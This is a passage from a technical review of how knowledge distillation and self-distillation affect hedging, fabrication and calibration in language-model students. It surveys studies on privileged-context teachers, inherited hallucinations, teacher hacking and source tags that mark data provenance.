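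On-policy self-distillation had a similar effect. With a teacher given the full solution, SDPO cut the 7B model's AIME 2024 score by about 40%, while GRPO raised it slightly, from 54.7% to 56.0%. The drop was smaller when the teacher's solution omitted the reasoning section. Qwen3-8B lost about 12% of its score in thinking mode, and the smaller Qwen3-1.7B lost 46%.

The same method helps on other tasks. On chemistry questions, SDPO improved accuracy quickly while shortening responses. Kim and colleagues point out that the chemistry dataset has only six main types of question, which also make up the test set. In mathematics, they varied the number of training problems from 1 to 512. With up to 128, SDPO soon scored well on the training problems, with responses up to eight times shorter. With 512, it fell behind GRPO even on the training problems. On new problems, SDPO did worst with the smallest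 training sets. A student needs doubt when a problem is new, but can manage without it when it has practised nearly the same task.

The change goes beyond wording in some models. SDPO lowered the 7B model's average token entropy from 0.378 to 0.248, as expected from the argument about entropy collapse. In Qwen3-8B without its thinking mode, entropy barely changed, from 0.100 to 0.099. Robert and Qader describe a self-distilled model that had higher token entropy than one trained with GRPO but fewer distinct ways of solving problems. Token entropy therefore doesn't reliably show what a student has lost.

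Asking the teacher to sound unsure didn't solve the problem. When Kim and colleagues told a model with the full solution to reason from scratch and include as much uncertainty as possible, it wrote 31.4 doubt words per response instead of 8.8. This was far below 182.5, and a student trained with that prompt still lost much of its accuracy.

### Training on solutions without doubt

Solutions written with the answer in view differ from ordinary ones in length and structure, as well as in how much doubt they express. To test the role of doubt more directly, Kim and colleagues penalised the ten words during GRPO training, without a better-informed teacher. Responses became shorter and scores fell, though less than with SDPO.

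In a related test, Kim, Luo and colleagues (*Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty*, 2026) asked each of five models to solve problems without expressing uncertainty, kept 800 correct solutions and fine-tuned the same model on them. No model saw any privileged context.

| Model | AIME 2024 before | AIME 2024 after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-32B | 80.0% | 43.3% |
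| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 50.0% | 30.0% |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | 16.7% | 10.0% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 16.7% | 3.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13.3% | 6.7% |

The 32B model went from solving 24 of the 30 problems to solving 13. Robert and Qader warn that scores on such a small test can differ by up to 15 points between random seeds, so the falls in the bottom three rows could partly be chance, but the 32B model's fall is much larger than 15 points. Fine-tuning alone is unlikely to be the cause, at least for the 7B model, which lost less than 4 points when it trained on 800 of its ordinary solutions.

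Doubt seems to help because it makes the model look again. When the researchers cut off failed solutions partway and inserted a phrase such as "Wait, is that correct?", which contained no information about the mistake, about 15% went on to reach the right answer. But across four reasoning models, only 16% to 37% of corrections that began with unprompted doubt occurred in solutions that had gone wrong. Doubt words can therefore improve accuracy without being a calibrated measure of confidence, and restoring them would not by itself restore calibration.

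### Which kinds of context do harm

Robert and Qader propose that privileged context is safe if the student can work out the same information for itself when the teacher is gone. A general plan for a proof may meet this test, while a bare final answer doesn't. They draw on work that measures the training signal for a token v as

log [π(v | x, z, y before t) / π(v | x, y before t)]

This is positive for words that the context makes more likely and negative for words that it makes less likely. A correct solution makes its own next steps more likely and "wait" less likely. The measurements by Kim and colleagues fit this account, since the teacher and student disagreed 1.9 to 6.8 times as much on every doubt word as they did on average.

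The table shows comparisons that Robert and Qader collect from other studies.

| What the teacher saw | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Final answer only | 59.5 on C-Eval, an exam benchmark, against 63.0 with no privileged context |
| Hints for each step, without the working | 71.3 on the same benchmark |
| Full solution | Scores of reasoning models fell by up to 17% |
| Critique that rewrites only the wrong steps | 5.3 points better than a full solution |
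| First half of a solution | Over 20% fewer cases of the student taking shortcuts |

Robert and Qader say that the evidence only partly supports their ranking of these contexts by risk, and that no study has compared them all with the same models and tests. The two C-Eval results come from a strong teacher and a weaker student, so they don't separate the effect of the teacher's extra information from that of its greater ability. In self-distillation, showing the teacher only the final answer changed the student little. Showing it full solutions harmed reasoning models but helped ordinary instruction-following ones.

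In *Privileged Context as Drift in On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Davion and Rui (2026) ran a more controlled comparison with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The teacher saw a worked solution, feedback on an earlier attempt, or a rewording of the question. Each kind of context came from a larger model, from the student with a checker, or from the student without one. They trained a student for each of the nine combinations on each of three datasets, 27 students in total.

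How far the student moved from the original model, measured as KL divergence per token, depended more on the kind of context than on its source. The largest divergence was typically 7.2 times the smallest when only the kind of context varied, compared with 1.4 times when only the source varied. Worked solutions moved the student furthest on ProofWriter, a set of logic puzzles, where one student ended up giving answers only five tokens long.

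Moving further did not always do harm. On ProofWriter, accuracy rose by as much as 49.5 points from the original model's 42.4%. On hard mathematics problems, worked solutions from the larger model cut accuracy by 7.7 points, and the other eight combinations made no clear difference. These results are consistent with the other studies' conclusion that full solutions are risky in hard mathematics, but they don't support a general rule against solutions. Davion and Rui trained only one student per combination and did not measure confidence.

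### From worked solutions to source documents

A teacher that reads a document and then answers as if from memory has as little reason to hedge as a teacher that is given the solution. The instruction to answer "as if from memory" also removes phrases such as "according to the passage", so the student learns from answers that express no doubt and don't indicate that they had a source.

But a student can sometimes work out a mathematical solution from the problem, while nobody can work out the opening year of an obscure bridge from its name. By Robert and Qader's test, a document full of such facts is close to a bare final answer. In mathematics, doubt can prompt the student to check a step, but with an unknown date there is nothing to check, so the useful response is to hedge or decline to answer. The losses on AIME therefore suggest that the student would stop hedging, but they don't predict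 how much factual accuracy it would lose.

All of these experiments also used contexts meant to help with the whole answer. A passage about the Harle Bridge supports the year but not the designer, and self-distillation would treat the two differently. When the teacher's distribution comes first in the loss, Robert and Qader show that the push on a token's score is proportional to

teacher's probability − student's probability

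Suppose the student gives "1931" a probability of 0.10 and the teacher, with the passage, gives it 0.98, so the push is 0.88. If the passage contains no hint about the designer, the teacher and student should guess alike, perhaps each giving "Orrin" 0.50, and the push is zero. Training would then raise the student's confidence only in the sourced statement.

This difference disappears when the student learns from a single written record. Each word in the record counts as if the teacher had given it a probability of 1, so the push is 0.90 for "1931" and 0.50 for "Orrin", and both statements make the student more confident. Self-distillation from token probabilities should therefore reinforce inventions less than an ordinary distilled dataset, provided the teacher and student are the same model. A different teacher might favour another name and push the student towards it.

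Zhang and colleagues' remedy could also be adapted to documents. A student would answer each question eight times without the passage, and a checker would compare its answers with the passage. If only one answer matched the passage's "1931", the student's confidence target would be 0.125. For questions about the designer, checking answers against reliable outside records would teach truth calibration, while checking them against the passage alone would give every designer a target of zero, which is closer to provenance calibration. However, the student might learn only that questions about designers get low numbers, so a fair test would need some passages that name the designer.

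None of these studies tried this, and no student was asked whether its answer had a source. The FLAME pilot, in which only the teacher saw retrieved documents, is closer to the document setting, but it measured accuracy rather than confidence. So the evidence that a better-informed teacher encourages unhedged answers is indirect for a student that learns from documents, and it concerns truth calibration only.

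## Whether students copy or amplify a teacher's fabrications

A student can copy a teacher's false claim, for example by naming Thomas Orrin whenever someone asks who designed the Harle Bridge. It can also copy the habit of inventing, and name a designer for another bridge when the passage mentions none. A developer can remove a copied claim by deleting one record, but the habit affects every bridge, including those absent from the dataset. Developers can test for copied claims by asking about subjects in the training data, and for the habit by giving the student passages that were not in its training data.

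Whether a student amplifies its teacher's fabrications depends on what it is compared with. Suppose a teacher adds an unsupported detail to 20% of new passages and its student does so for 30%. The student is worse than its teacher, but if the same small model would have reached 35% after training on human-written records, distillation helped, and the model's size explains the remaining gap. The dialogue models that invented more than the human writers they learned from were not compared with a control of this kind.

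### Learning how a label relates to its text

The bridge record presents an invented statement as an "extracted fact". Rogulsky, Popovic and Färber (2024) studied a similar fault in *The Effects of Hallucinations in Synthetic Training Data for Relation Extraction*. A relation-extraction model reads a text and lists the facts in it, such as (Alan Bean, birth date, March 15, 1932). Developers often make its training data in reverse, by giving a language model a list of facts, which serves as the label, and asking it to write a text around them. If the language model adds Nikola Tesla's birthday, the text contains a fact that the label lacks.

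Rogulsky and colleagues call such an addition relevant if the extraction model is meant to extract that type of fact, and irrelevant otherwise. For a model that extracts only birth dates, Tesla's birthday is relevant and Bean's job as an astronaut is irrelevant. They used Llama 2 to write the irrelevant additions and imitated the effect of relevant ones with incomplete labels. They compared two versions of the same 3,053 documents, one with an average of 28.1 labelled facts per document and the other with 12.5. In a separate set of short texts, they deleted one random fact from every label that had at least two, or attached an unrelated text without adding its facts to the label. The table shows results on test texts with full labels. Precision is the share of extracted facts that are right, and recall is the share of all labelled facts that the model extracts.

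| Training data | Precision | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Documents with fuller labels | 89.9% | 68.8% |
| The same documents with many facts unlabelled | 94.9% | 29.6% |
| Original short texts | 93.1% | 93.0% |
| Short texts with one fact deleted from the label | 91.4% | 73.9% |
| Short texts with an unrelated, unlabelled text attached | 93.1% | 73.0% |
| Short texts with irrelevant details from Llama 2 | 92.6% | 91.0% |

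The models learned to leave out facts when labeling texts they had never seen, at roughly the rate facts were missing from their training labels. The sparser document labels had 44% as many facts as the fuller ones, and recall fell to 43% of its former level. In the short texts, 72% of the facts remained after the deletions, and recall fell to 79% of its former level. Because those deletions were random, the model could not learn which facts to omit, only that labels tend to be incomplete.

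In these experiments, the labels left out information that was in the text, so the models extracted too little, and precision hardly fell. The bridge record has the opposite error. Its label includes information that is not in its passage, so by the same reasoning a student should extract too much. Rogulsky and colleagues did not test this or measure confidence.

The small effect of the irrelevant details suggests that inventions do the most harm in fields that an extraction model has to fill, such as the designer in the bridge record. The model can ignore a remark about astronauts because it never has to output one.

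### Memorised translations and repeated phrases

Dankers and Raunak (2025), in *Memorization Inheritance in Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation for Neural Machine Translation*, included the control that the dialogue study lacked. They trained a large teacher on existing translations and then had it translate the same source sentences. They trained a smaller student on the teacher's translations and a baseline model of the student's size on the originals. They tested English and German in both directions, English and Polish in both directions, and French to German. The students translated better than the baselines in all five directions.

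Dankers and Raunak also counted cases of extractive memorisation, in which a model produces the whole training translation after seeing at most 75% of the source sentence. As a share of the original translations that each model reproduced exactly, these cases were on average 57% more common in students than in baselines, though less common than in teachers. This is surprising because, on average, only 18.4% of the original translations appeared word for word in the students' training data.

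Most of what the students memorised in this way (59%) existed only in the teacher's version of the data. One source line read "Electrical industry in Dominican Republic AmarillasLatinas.net". When the researchers cut off the end of the line, the student still added the web address, but the teacher did not. A student can therefore take a detail that was sourced in the teacher's original translation and repeat it where the input no longer supports it.

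Dankers and Raunak also counted repetitive hallucinations, which are translations that repeat the same pair of words at least ten times. These were on average 31% more common in students than in baselines, but the difference varied widely.

| Language pair | Teacher | Student | Baseline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English to German | 12 | 21 | 14 |
| German to English | 20 | 32 | 23 |
| Polish to English | 21 | 44 | 48 |
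| English to Polish | 16 | 37 | 33 |
| French to German | 18 | 73 | 45 |

The figures are repetitive hallucinations per 100,000 translations. Every student produced more of them than its teacher, but every baseline did too, so part of the increase comes from the model being smaller. From Polish to English, the student produced slightly fewer than the baseline.

How the teacher generates its translations also affects the students' repetition rate. In the main experiments, the teacher always chose the most probable next word. When it instead kept several candidate translations and picked the best (beam search), the students' repetition rate fell, in some cases below the baseline's. Another remedy was to fine-tune the teacher for just 200 steps on 500,000 examples that it already translated confidently and almost exactly as in the original data. This cut the students' repetition by 59% on average,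 with almost no change in translation quality. Fine-tuning on random examples did not reduce repetition.

Students seldom reproduced the translations in which the teacher had least confidence, and they often produced better ones. They also improved on the teacher where the original translations were poor, which Dankers and Raunak call amplified denoising. These same students memorised and repeated more than the baselines did.

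Dankers and Raunak's result does not show that a student would ignore a designer's name that the teacher had only guessed, because they averaged the teacher's confidence over all the words in a translation. A sentence such as "The bridge opened in 1931 and was designed by Thomas Orrin" could have a high average even if the teacher was unsure of the surname. Repeated phrases are also a different fault from invented facts, because a reader notices them at once, while a plausible designer's name looks like any other fact.

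### Whether one sampled answer makes a student too certain

A copied fabrication does more harm if the student also becomes more certain than its teacher was. Cui and Pei (2026) argue in *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* that training a student on only one sampled answer per question makes it more certain than its teacher. They used GPT-2 as the teacher and the smaller DistilGPT2 as the student, both tiny by current standards, on biomedical questions. When they sampled 1,000 responses from each model and compared the meanings numerically, the student's responses were noticeably less varied than the teacher's.

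They support this with an inequality about entropy H:

average of H(student) ≤ H(average student) ≤ H(teacher)

The average is over students that learned from different samples. The left-hand step always holds, because a mixture of distributions has at least as much entropy as those distributions have on average. The right-hand step is an assumption. Cui and Pei checked an approximate version of it, using variance in place of entropy, and it held for at least 99.96% of prompts.

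In a later experiment in the same paper, by contrast, twenty students that started from identical weights and trained on identical teacher answers gave slightly more varied responses than the teacher. Cui and Pei explain that the theorem did not apply because the teacher's answers were fixed this time, so the teacher's entropy during training was effectively zero.

That explains why the two results do not contradict the theorem, but not why the students behaved differently. In both experiments, each student learned from one answer per question, so it was unaffected by whether other students received the same answer. Differences in how the responses were measured may explain more of this. The earlier comparison reduced 1,000 responses to a single dimension and showed one student, while the later one took 20 responses per model and averaged the variance over all dimensions. Responses can vary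 less along one dimension without varying less overall.

The comparison with a same-size model also counts against a general narrowing of responses. Cui and Pei fine-tuned DistilGPT2 directly on the reference answers and measured an average distance of 0.505 between ten of its responses to the same prompt. The distance was 0.666 to 0.686 for students that learned from one teacher answer per question, so distillation had made this small model's responses more varied. The mixture formula also predicts no narrowing if the student sees many similar questions and cannot memorise each answer, because the samples together still reflect the teacher's proportions.

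By contrast, taking the teacher's most probable answer removes the alternatives from every example. Cui and Pei tested this with simple classifiers, training each student only on its teacher's top labels. On a dataset of forest types, a logistic regression student was about as accurate as its teacher (71.7% versus 71.8%), but its average entropy was 0.408 instead of 0.800. On images of handwritten digits, average entropy fell from 0.233 to 0.094, again with the same accuracy. On three smaller datasets, the changes were slight or inconsistent.

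Cui and Pei do not count these drops as significant because the one-standard-deviation ranges around the two averages overlap. But those ranges show how much entropy varies between test examples, not how precisely the averages are known. With 10,000 and 14,000 test examples, drops this large cannot be chance. These students became more certain without becoming more accurate. The same could happen to a language model trained on a teacher's single most probable answer to each question.

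Training on five teacher answers per question instead of one helped the student better reflect the teacher's uncertainty. The variation in the student's responses followed the teacher's more closely from prompt to prompt (R² rose from 0.071 to 0.138), and the responses came closer to the reference answers. Cui and Pei describe this as a reduction in hallucination, but they measured similarity in meaning and did not count false claims.

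### Teachers that made students more faithful

Using the teacher's token probabilities instead of single answers should avoid the loss of uncertainty. Nguyen, He and colleagues (2025), in *Smoothing Out Hallucinations*, tested whether this also reduces unsupported statements. They fine-tuned three students on Dolly, a set of general instructions and responses, with the loss

L = L_text + α · L_teacher

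where L_text is the usual loss on the written response, L_teacher compares the student's token probabilities with the teacher's, and α sets the teacher's influence. They then had the students summarise news articles from two collections, CNN/Daily Mail and XSum. The table shows how consistent the summaries were with the articles according to an automatic checker, with the largest α used for each model.

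| Student | CNN/Daily Mail, text only | CNN/Daily Mail, with teacher | XSum, text only | XSum, with teacher |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-7B | 86.3% | 87.7% | 73.8% | 76.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 93.5% | 93.8% | 79.2% | 80.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.3% | 92.5% | 76.0% | 77.6% |

All six scores improved, but by no more than 2.4 points. A second measure, based on the model's attention to the article, got worse in three of the six comparisons. There was no human evaluation.

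The paper's example of success appears to contain an invention. The article reports that the rugby player Josh Strauss will join Sale Sharks. The ordinary student instead wrote a history of the club, most of it absent from the article. The student that had a teacher kept to the story but added that Strauss had signed a "two-year contract". The article as printed does not give the contract's length, yet Nguyen and colleagues call the addition a refinement. Like Orrin, the contract length is an unsupported detail in an otherwise faithful text.

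The teachers in this study saw the same prompt as their students, so they had no privileged context. For Llama-3.1 and Qwen2.5, the teachers only assigned probabilities to responses that were already in Dolly. The improvement therefore shows that probabilities can be a better training signal than text alone, but it is weak evidence about datasets in which a teacher invents details. Nguyen and colleagues warn that a student may inherit its teacher's hallucinations.

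Lewis, White and colleagues (2025), in *Winning Big with Small Models*, trained students on text written by teachers. The students answered questions about a Samsung television, given the relevant passage of the manual. One group trained on 534 crowdworker questions answered by Llama-3-8B. Another trained on 416 questions and answers that either Llama-3-8B or GPT-4o had written from the manual. All the students were Llama-3-8B, so those trained on Llama's data learned from text their own model had written. Three annotators judged 100 answers from each student.

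| Model | Answers with a hallucination | Good answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3-8B without fine-tuning | 13 | 75 |
| Crowdworkers' questions, answers cleaned by hand | 14 | 69 |
| Crowdworkers' questions, answers cleaned by GPT-4o | 13 | 70 |
| Questions and answers by GPT-4o | 9 | 78 |
| Questions and answers by Llama-3-8B | 7 | 82 |
| The same Llama data with 100 extra refusals | 6 | 91 |

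Models wrote the answers in every group, so the comparison does not test human answers against synthetic ones. The crowdworkers' questions were shorter and more varied, which may have made them harder to learn from. Most of the differences are too small to be reliable with 100 answers. Only the last student gave significantly more good answers than the original model.

GPT-4o also corrected the model-written data before training, so the students saw fewer inventions than the teachers had produced. Both teacher and student had the manual passage, so the student could learn to take its answers from it. Lewis and colleagues point out that the teacher and student in FLAME were not matched in this way. Their results suggest that synthetic data can be safe for an open-book student if the data is checked first. The results do not apply to a closed-book student or to unchecked data.

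The extra refusals show that a student can also copy a good habit. The researchers took 100 training questions, replaced the right passage with a random one, and had Llama-3-8B write a reply. A typical reply was that it could not find any information about the requested setting in that section. After this training, the student correctly declined 31 questions, up from 26 before. The equivalent for the bridge records would be passages that don't name a designer, paired with the answer "not stated".

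Lewis and colleagues also found that familiar text made better training data. For each manual section, they chose between a question-answer pair from GPT-4o and one from Llama, based on how predictable each was to the student model before training. According to an automatic check, the manual supported 91.0% of the claims made by a student trained on the more familiar half-and-half mixture, and 88.3% of those made by a student trained on the less familiar one. This agrees with the earlier experiments on unfamiliar answers, although here the passage was available and only the wording and choice of question differed.

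### Imitating the teacher too closely

A student can become more like its teacher while moving away from what the teacher was meant to represent. *On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation* (Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment designed to detect this. The experiment used a model with three billion parameters, called the oracle, to stand in for the truth. A smaller teacher learned from the oracle's responses, and a still smaller student trained briefly on the oracle before learning from the teacher. The researchers could then measure the student's distance from both the teacher and the oracle.

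When the student made 50 passes through a fixed set of teacher responses to news articles, it kept getting closer to the teacher, but its distance from the oracle fell at first and then rose. The researchers call this teacher hacking. It differs from ordinary overfitting because the student continued to approach the teacher even on new prompts. The distance from the oracle did not rise when the teacher or student wrote fresh responses throughout training, and teacher hacking was not a problem in runs of one to three passes.

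More varied prompts also helped. The drift was worse when the same number of responses came from fewer prompts, with several responses each. Adding responses to a fixed set of prompts reduced it. One proposal is to ask a teacher each question twice to expose its guesses. If a developer halves the number of passages to keep the total number of answers the same, the student may learn more of the teacher's peculiarities.

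Tiapkin and colleagues measured distances between distributions, not false statements, and their oracle is also imperfect. Still, a student could learn a teacher's tendency to fill empty fields in this way. The risk would be greatest when a developer reuses a small set of records many times, which is common when a student has to memorise a particular collection of documents.

Some reports of students that collapse into confident error involve unusual teachers. *Distillation Traps and Guards* (Zhan, Jing and colleagues, 2026) describes students that make up facts, abandon right answers after needless checking, or repeat short phrases. All of the students in this analysis had learned from teachers that the researchers had deliberately made hard to distil, to stop competitors from copying a model. The researchers had trained these teachers with one reward for right answers and another for text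 to which a much smaller model assigned low probability.

On a test of common-sense questions, Qwen3-1.7B scored 74.4% before distillation and 74.0% after ordinary on-policy distillation. After distillation from the altered teacher, it scored 26.3%, although that teacher scored 83.9%. A capable teacher can therefore make its student much worse, but this result doesn't show how often normal teachers do so.

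Zhan and colleagues hypothesize that the made-up facts come from overconfidence the teacher acquired during reinforcement learning, which can reward guessing. Their main evidence is that students often gave the right answer at least once in 16 attempts while their most common answer was wrong. This shows that the students were inconsistent, which could indicate low confidence as easily as high confidence.

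Their measurements of unaltered teachers are more relevant to ordinary projects. They had students answer each question several times, then checked whether the distillation loss favoured a right answer or a wrong one. With Qwen3-1.7B as the student and Qwen3-8B as the teacher, the loss favoured a wrong answer for 36.3% of the questions in one mathematics set and 59.7% of those in SuperGPQA, a set of specialist knowledge questions. With a teacher four times as large, the SuperGPQA figure was no lower, at 65.6%. Because the loss is summed over every token, a lower loss can reflect an answer's length rather than the teacher's confidence in it.

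These figures are one reason to doubt that on-policy distillation will correct a student's inventions. Another is that the teacher might have invented the same name.

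## Experiments with tags that mark where data came from

A developer who expects invented statements to survive training can mark them with source tags. A source tag is a token or short text attached to training data that indicates where the data came from or how reliable it is. In most experiments, the tag goes into the model's input, before the text that the student learns to write, and the user picks a tag when asking a question. Models can also learn to write such tags themselves, but that requires different training.

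With tags, the student can fit two distributions instead of one mixture:

π(y | x, sourced) and π(y | x, invented)

In the earlier example of the thousand county bridges, a student trained without tags gives "Orrin" a probability of 0.19. A student trained with tags gives it 0.10 when the user asks for a sourced answer and 0.40 when the user asks for an invented one.

These two probabilities, together with the fact that 70% of the names are sourced, are enough to calculate what share of the "Orrin" answers are invented. The single figure of 0.19 is not. Tags could therefore make provenance calibration possible in principle, though the researchers who tested them did not try this calculation. The calculation doesn't help if sourced and invented answers contain the same mix of names. If "Orrin" made up 19% of both, the estimated chance that it was sourced would be 70%, the same as for any other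 name.

A closed-book student has no passage to consult when it is prompted with the "sourced" tag. If it never learned who designed a bridge, the tag only makes it guess the sort of name that appears in passages about designers, which is less likely to be "Orrin". An open-book student can follow the tag more reliably by repeating only what its passage contains.

A developer can tag whole records or single statements.

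| Tagging | What the student sees in training |
| --- | --- |
| None | The bridge opened in 1931. Thomas Orrin designed it. |
| One tag per record | (partly sourced) The bridge opened in 1931. Thomas Orrin designed it. |
| One tag per statement | (sourced) The bridge opened in 1931. (invented) Thomas Orrin designed it. |

Tagging whole records is a problem when the teacher invents a designer in every record. No record then qualifies as "fully sourced", so the student never sees the tag that users will want to request. Tagging individual statements avoids this, since the dataset contains plenty of sourced dates. But someone has to judge whether each statement is sourced, and when the student generates text, something has to supply a tag before each new statement.

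### Tags in machine translation

Translation researchers were using tags before anyone distilled large language models. To get more training data, they had a model translate human-written sentences from the target language back into the source language, which gave them pairs with a machine-written input and a human-written output. Adding noise to the inputs improved the final translator, supposedly by making them more varied. In *Tagged Back-Translation*, Caswell, Chelba and Grangier (2019) argued that the noise mostly just showed the model which inputs were synthetic. They replaced the noise with one extra token to mark those inputs. This beat the noise method for English and Romanian and matched it for English and German.

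*No Language Left Behind* (2022), a project to translate between 200 languages, compared training without tags, with a single tag, and with finer tags for different kinds of data. The finer tags worked best. When a trained model is used, its input normally has no tag, so it translates the way it learned to from human translations. *Translationese as a Language in "Multilingual" NMT* (2019) mentions an earlier test that tagged the input as synthetic instead, which lowered BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations.

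Back-translation is only partly like the bridge record. It puts the unreliable text in the input, and the model still learns to write a good human sentence, whereas a student trained on the bridge record learns to write the unreliable text because it is in the output.

Instead of tagging the data, Abdulmumin, Galadanci and Garba (2019), in *Tag-less Back-Translation*, trained a translator on the synthetic pairs first and then on the human-translated pairs. The table gives BLEU scores, where higher is better.

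| Training data | Vietnamese to English | German to English |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human translations only | 22.22 | 20.95 |
| Both kinds mixed, no tags | 25.28 | 25.87 |
| Both kinds mixed, synthetic pairs tagged | 25.05 | 27.75 |
| Synthetic pairs first, then human translations | 26.83 | 28.83 |

Tagging helped with German but not with Vietnamese. Training in two stages helped with both, but the order mattered. When the human translations came first and the synthetic pairs second, the Vietnamese score fell to 18.91, worse than using no synthetic data. These were small models of a type that is now obsolete, so the sizes of the gains may not carry over.

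For the bridge data, the equivalent would be to train on every record first and finish with the fully sourced ones. The student would then tend to write sourced records without the user having to supply a tag. But the student might still remember "Orrin" from the first stage, and nothing would mark that name as less reliable than the date.

### Tagging each example by how much is unsupported

WikiBio is a dataset of Wikipedia biographies that pairs each article's information box, which serves as the source, with the article's first sentence. The sentences were not written from the boxes, and about 62% of them contain information that the box lacks. Filippova (2020), in *Controlled Hallucinations*, kept all of these sentences but tagged each one with an estimate of how much of it was unsupported by the box.

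She tried two ways of making the estimate. The simpler one measures word overlap:

score = 1 − (different words in the sentence that also occur in the source) / (different words in the sentence)

"The bridge opened in 1931 and was designed by Thomas Orrin" has 11 different words. Six of them also appear in "The Harle Bridge opened in 1931 and replaced a ferry", so the score is 1 − 6/11, or about 0.45. With this method, a paraphrased word raises the score as much as an invented one.

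The other estimate compares two language models trained to write WikiBio sentences, only one of which was given the boxes. A word counts as unsupported if the model with the box fails to predict it and also gives it a lower probability than the model without the box. Suppose a box lists a profession but no nationality, and the sentence includes "is a French writer". After "is a", the model with the box predicts "writer". The model without the box doesn't favor "writer" in this way and gives "French" a higher probability than the first model does, so "French" counts as unsupported. The score is the share of unsupported words in the sentence.

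This method allows for paraphrase and simple inference, but it could miss a systematic invention because the model with the box learns from the same noisy sentences that it helps to score. If every bridge record named a designer, both models would learn to predict one, and "designed by" would not stand out.

Filippova divided the scores into five levels and put a tag for the level in front of each box. After training, she always requested the lowest level. Human raters judged sentences for 200 boxes, with three ratings for each. Coverage is the number of table cells whose information appears in the sentence.

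| Model | Fluent | Faithful | Faithful or mostly faithful | Coverage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No tags | 90% | 51% | 67% | 4.5 |
| Word-overlap tags | 93% | 76% | 82% | 4.3 |
| Two-model tags | 96% | 66% | 80% | 4.5 |

With the two-model tags, faithfulness rose by 15 points with no loss of coverage, so the model did not improve just by saying less. Deleting noisy data worked less well than tagging it. A model trained on only the cleanest fifth of the examples, as measured by word overlap, had lower precision and recall than the model with word-overlap tags when outputs were automatically compared with the box and the original sentence. The tagged model could learn how to write from all the examples while still learning how accurate to be from the clean ones.

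These ratings come close to measuring provenance calibration. A user who took the lowest tag as a guarantee that the box supported the sentence would be wrong for 24% of the sentences with one kind of tag and 34% with the other. Noisy data alone does not explain these errors, because about 38% of the original sentences added nothing to their boxes, more than enough to fill the lowest fifth. Either the scores put some unfaithful sentences in that fifth, or the student added details despite the tag. The raters also accepted common background knowledge as support, so some true additions counted as faithful.

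The student in Filippova's experiment had the infobox in its input throughout. The result is good evidence that a student with the source in its input can learn to leave out invented statements on request, but it has little bearing on a student that answers from memory.

### Labelling single words

One WikiBio infobox lists the name, sport and team of Kian Emadi, a track cyclist. The sentence paired with it adds that he was born on 29 July 1992 and is British. A single tag for this sentence would cover two supported details and two unsupported ones. Rebuffel, Roberti and colleagues (2021), in *Controlling Hallucinations at Word Level in Data-to-Text Generation*, labelled each word instead.

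Their program scores every noun, adjective and number by how often it occurs alongside the entries in the box across the whole dataset. It then splits each sentence into short statements based on the sentence's grammar and averages the scores within each statement, so that "29 July 1992" gets one label. On 300 sentences, the labels agreed with human judgements for 87.5% of words. Of the words the program marked as unsupported, 80.6% really were, but it found only 59.8% of all unsupported words.

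In place of a tag in the input, the labels control three parallel parts of the model, for content, hallucination and fluency. The model's state at each word is a weighted sum:

state = w₁ · content + w₂ · hallucination + w₃ · fluency

During training, the fluency part has a fixed weight of 0.5. The other 0.5 goes to the content part for supported words and to the hallucination part for unsupported ones. After training, the developer sets the weights. The best setting was 0.4 for content, 0.1 for hallucination and 0.5 for fluency, because turning the hallucination part off made the sentences slightly more precise but less complete.

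On WikiBio, human raters found 76.6% of this model's sentences fully factual, compared with 32.0% of the original Wikipedia sentences. A model trained on text from which the researchers had deleted the unsupported words scored 86.1%, but its sentences were less fluent and contained fewer facts (4.07 on average, instead of 4.46).

Rebuffel and colleagues ran a harder test on ToTTo, a dataset that pairs selected cells of Wikipedia tables with sentences. They trained on the original, uncleaned sentences and included their own version of Filippova's word-overlap tags.

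| Method | Fully fluent | Fully factual | Coverage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No labels | 26.5% | 20.6% | 2.82 |
| Unsupported words deleted | 8.8% | 50.0% | 2.71 |
| One tag per sentence | 38.2% | 32.4% | 2.73 |
| Word labels | 50.0% | 55.9% | 3.61 |

They attribute the weak result for sentence tags to the training data, which had too few sentences with a score of zero for the model to learn what a clean sentence looks like. Record tags would face the same difficulty if every bridge record contained an invented designer. The evidence is only suggestive, because all the percentages in the table are consistent with a sample of just 34 sentences, and the two methods also used different model designs. On WikiBio, where clean examples are common, the two methods had almost the same precision (79.0% and 79.5%), and word labels mainly improved recall.

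### Tags that change what a student absorbs

Training determines how far a closed-book student relies on each statement. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested whether tags can influence this. They used Pythia 2.8B, an open language model, and facts about 4,000 famous people, with six questions about each person.

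The researchers replaced people's names with random strings, so that "xyz" might stand for Cleopatra. Some training documents were definitions made up of a tag, an alias and a name, such as "qwerty xyz Cleopatra". The tag, here "qwerty", was also a random string, so the model could not know its meaning in advance. Other documents contained questions about the alias and their answers, such as "What did xyz do?" and "Queen".

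In the first stage of training, definitions marked with one tag always agreed with the answers elsewhere in the data, while definitions marked with another tag never did. For example, if a definition with the unreliable tag identified "abc" as Socrates, the answers about "abc" were false of Socrates. The model could learn which tag was reliable only by combining separate documents.

The second stage introduced new aliases, again with both tags, but without any questions or answers, so only the tag indicated whether a definition was right. When the researchers then asked about the new aliases, the model answered more questions correctly if the definition had carried the reliable tag. The gap was small for questions about a person's life and wider for direct ones such as "What is the name of xyz?". It appeared across 20 repeats with different random strings and in other model families. In the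 Pythia family, it first became noticeable at one billion parameters.

The model learned the text of both kinds of definition equally well, since its training loss on them was practically the same, but it did not use them equally to answer questions. One proposed explanation is that the two kinds change the model's weights differently. After the first stage, learning a new definition with the reliable tag moved the weights in a direction closer to the one that would help with questions about that person than learning one with the other tag did. Krasheninnikov and colleagues measured this difference but do not claim to know its cause.

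Statements with the unreliable tag still affected the model. In the first stage, false definitions slightly lowered accuracy compared with having no definition, even though the model had seen answers that contradicted them. In the second stage, the model learned some of the definitions with the unreliable tag. A student that sees "Orrin" after an "invented" tag would therefore probably still learn the name, but less thoroughly.

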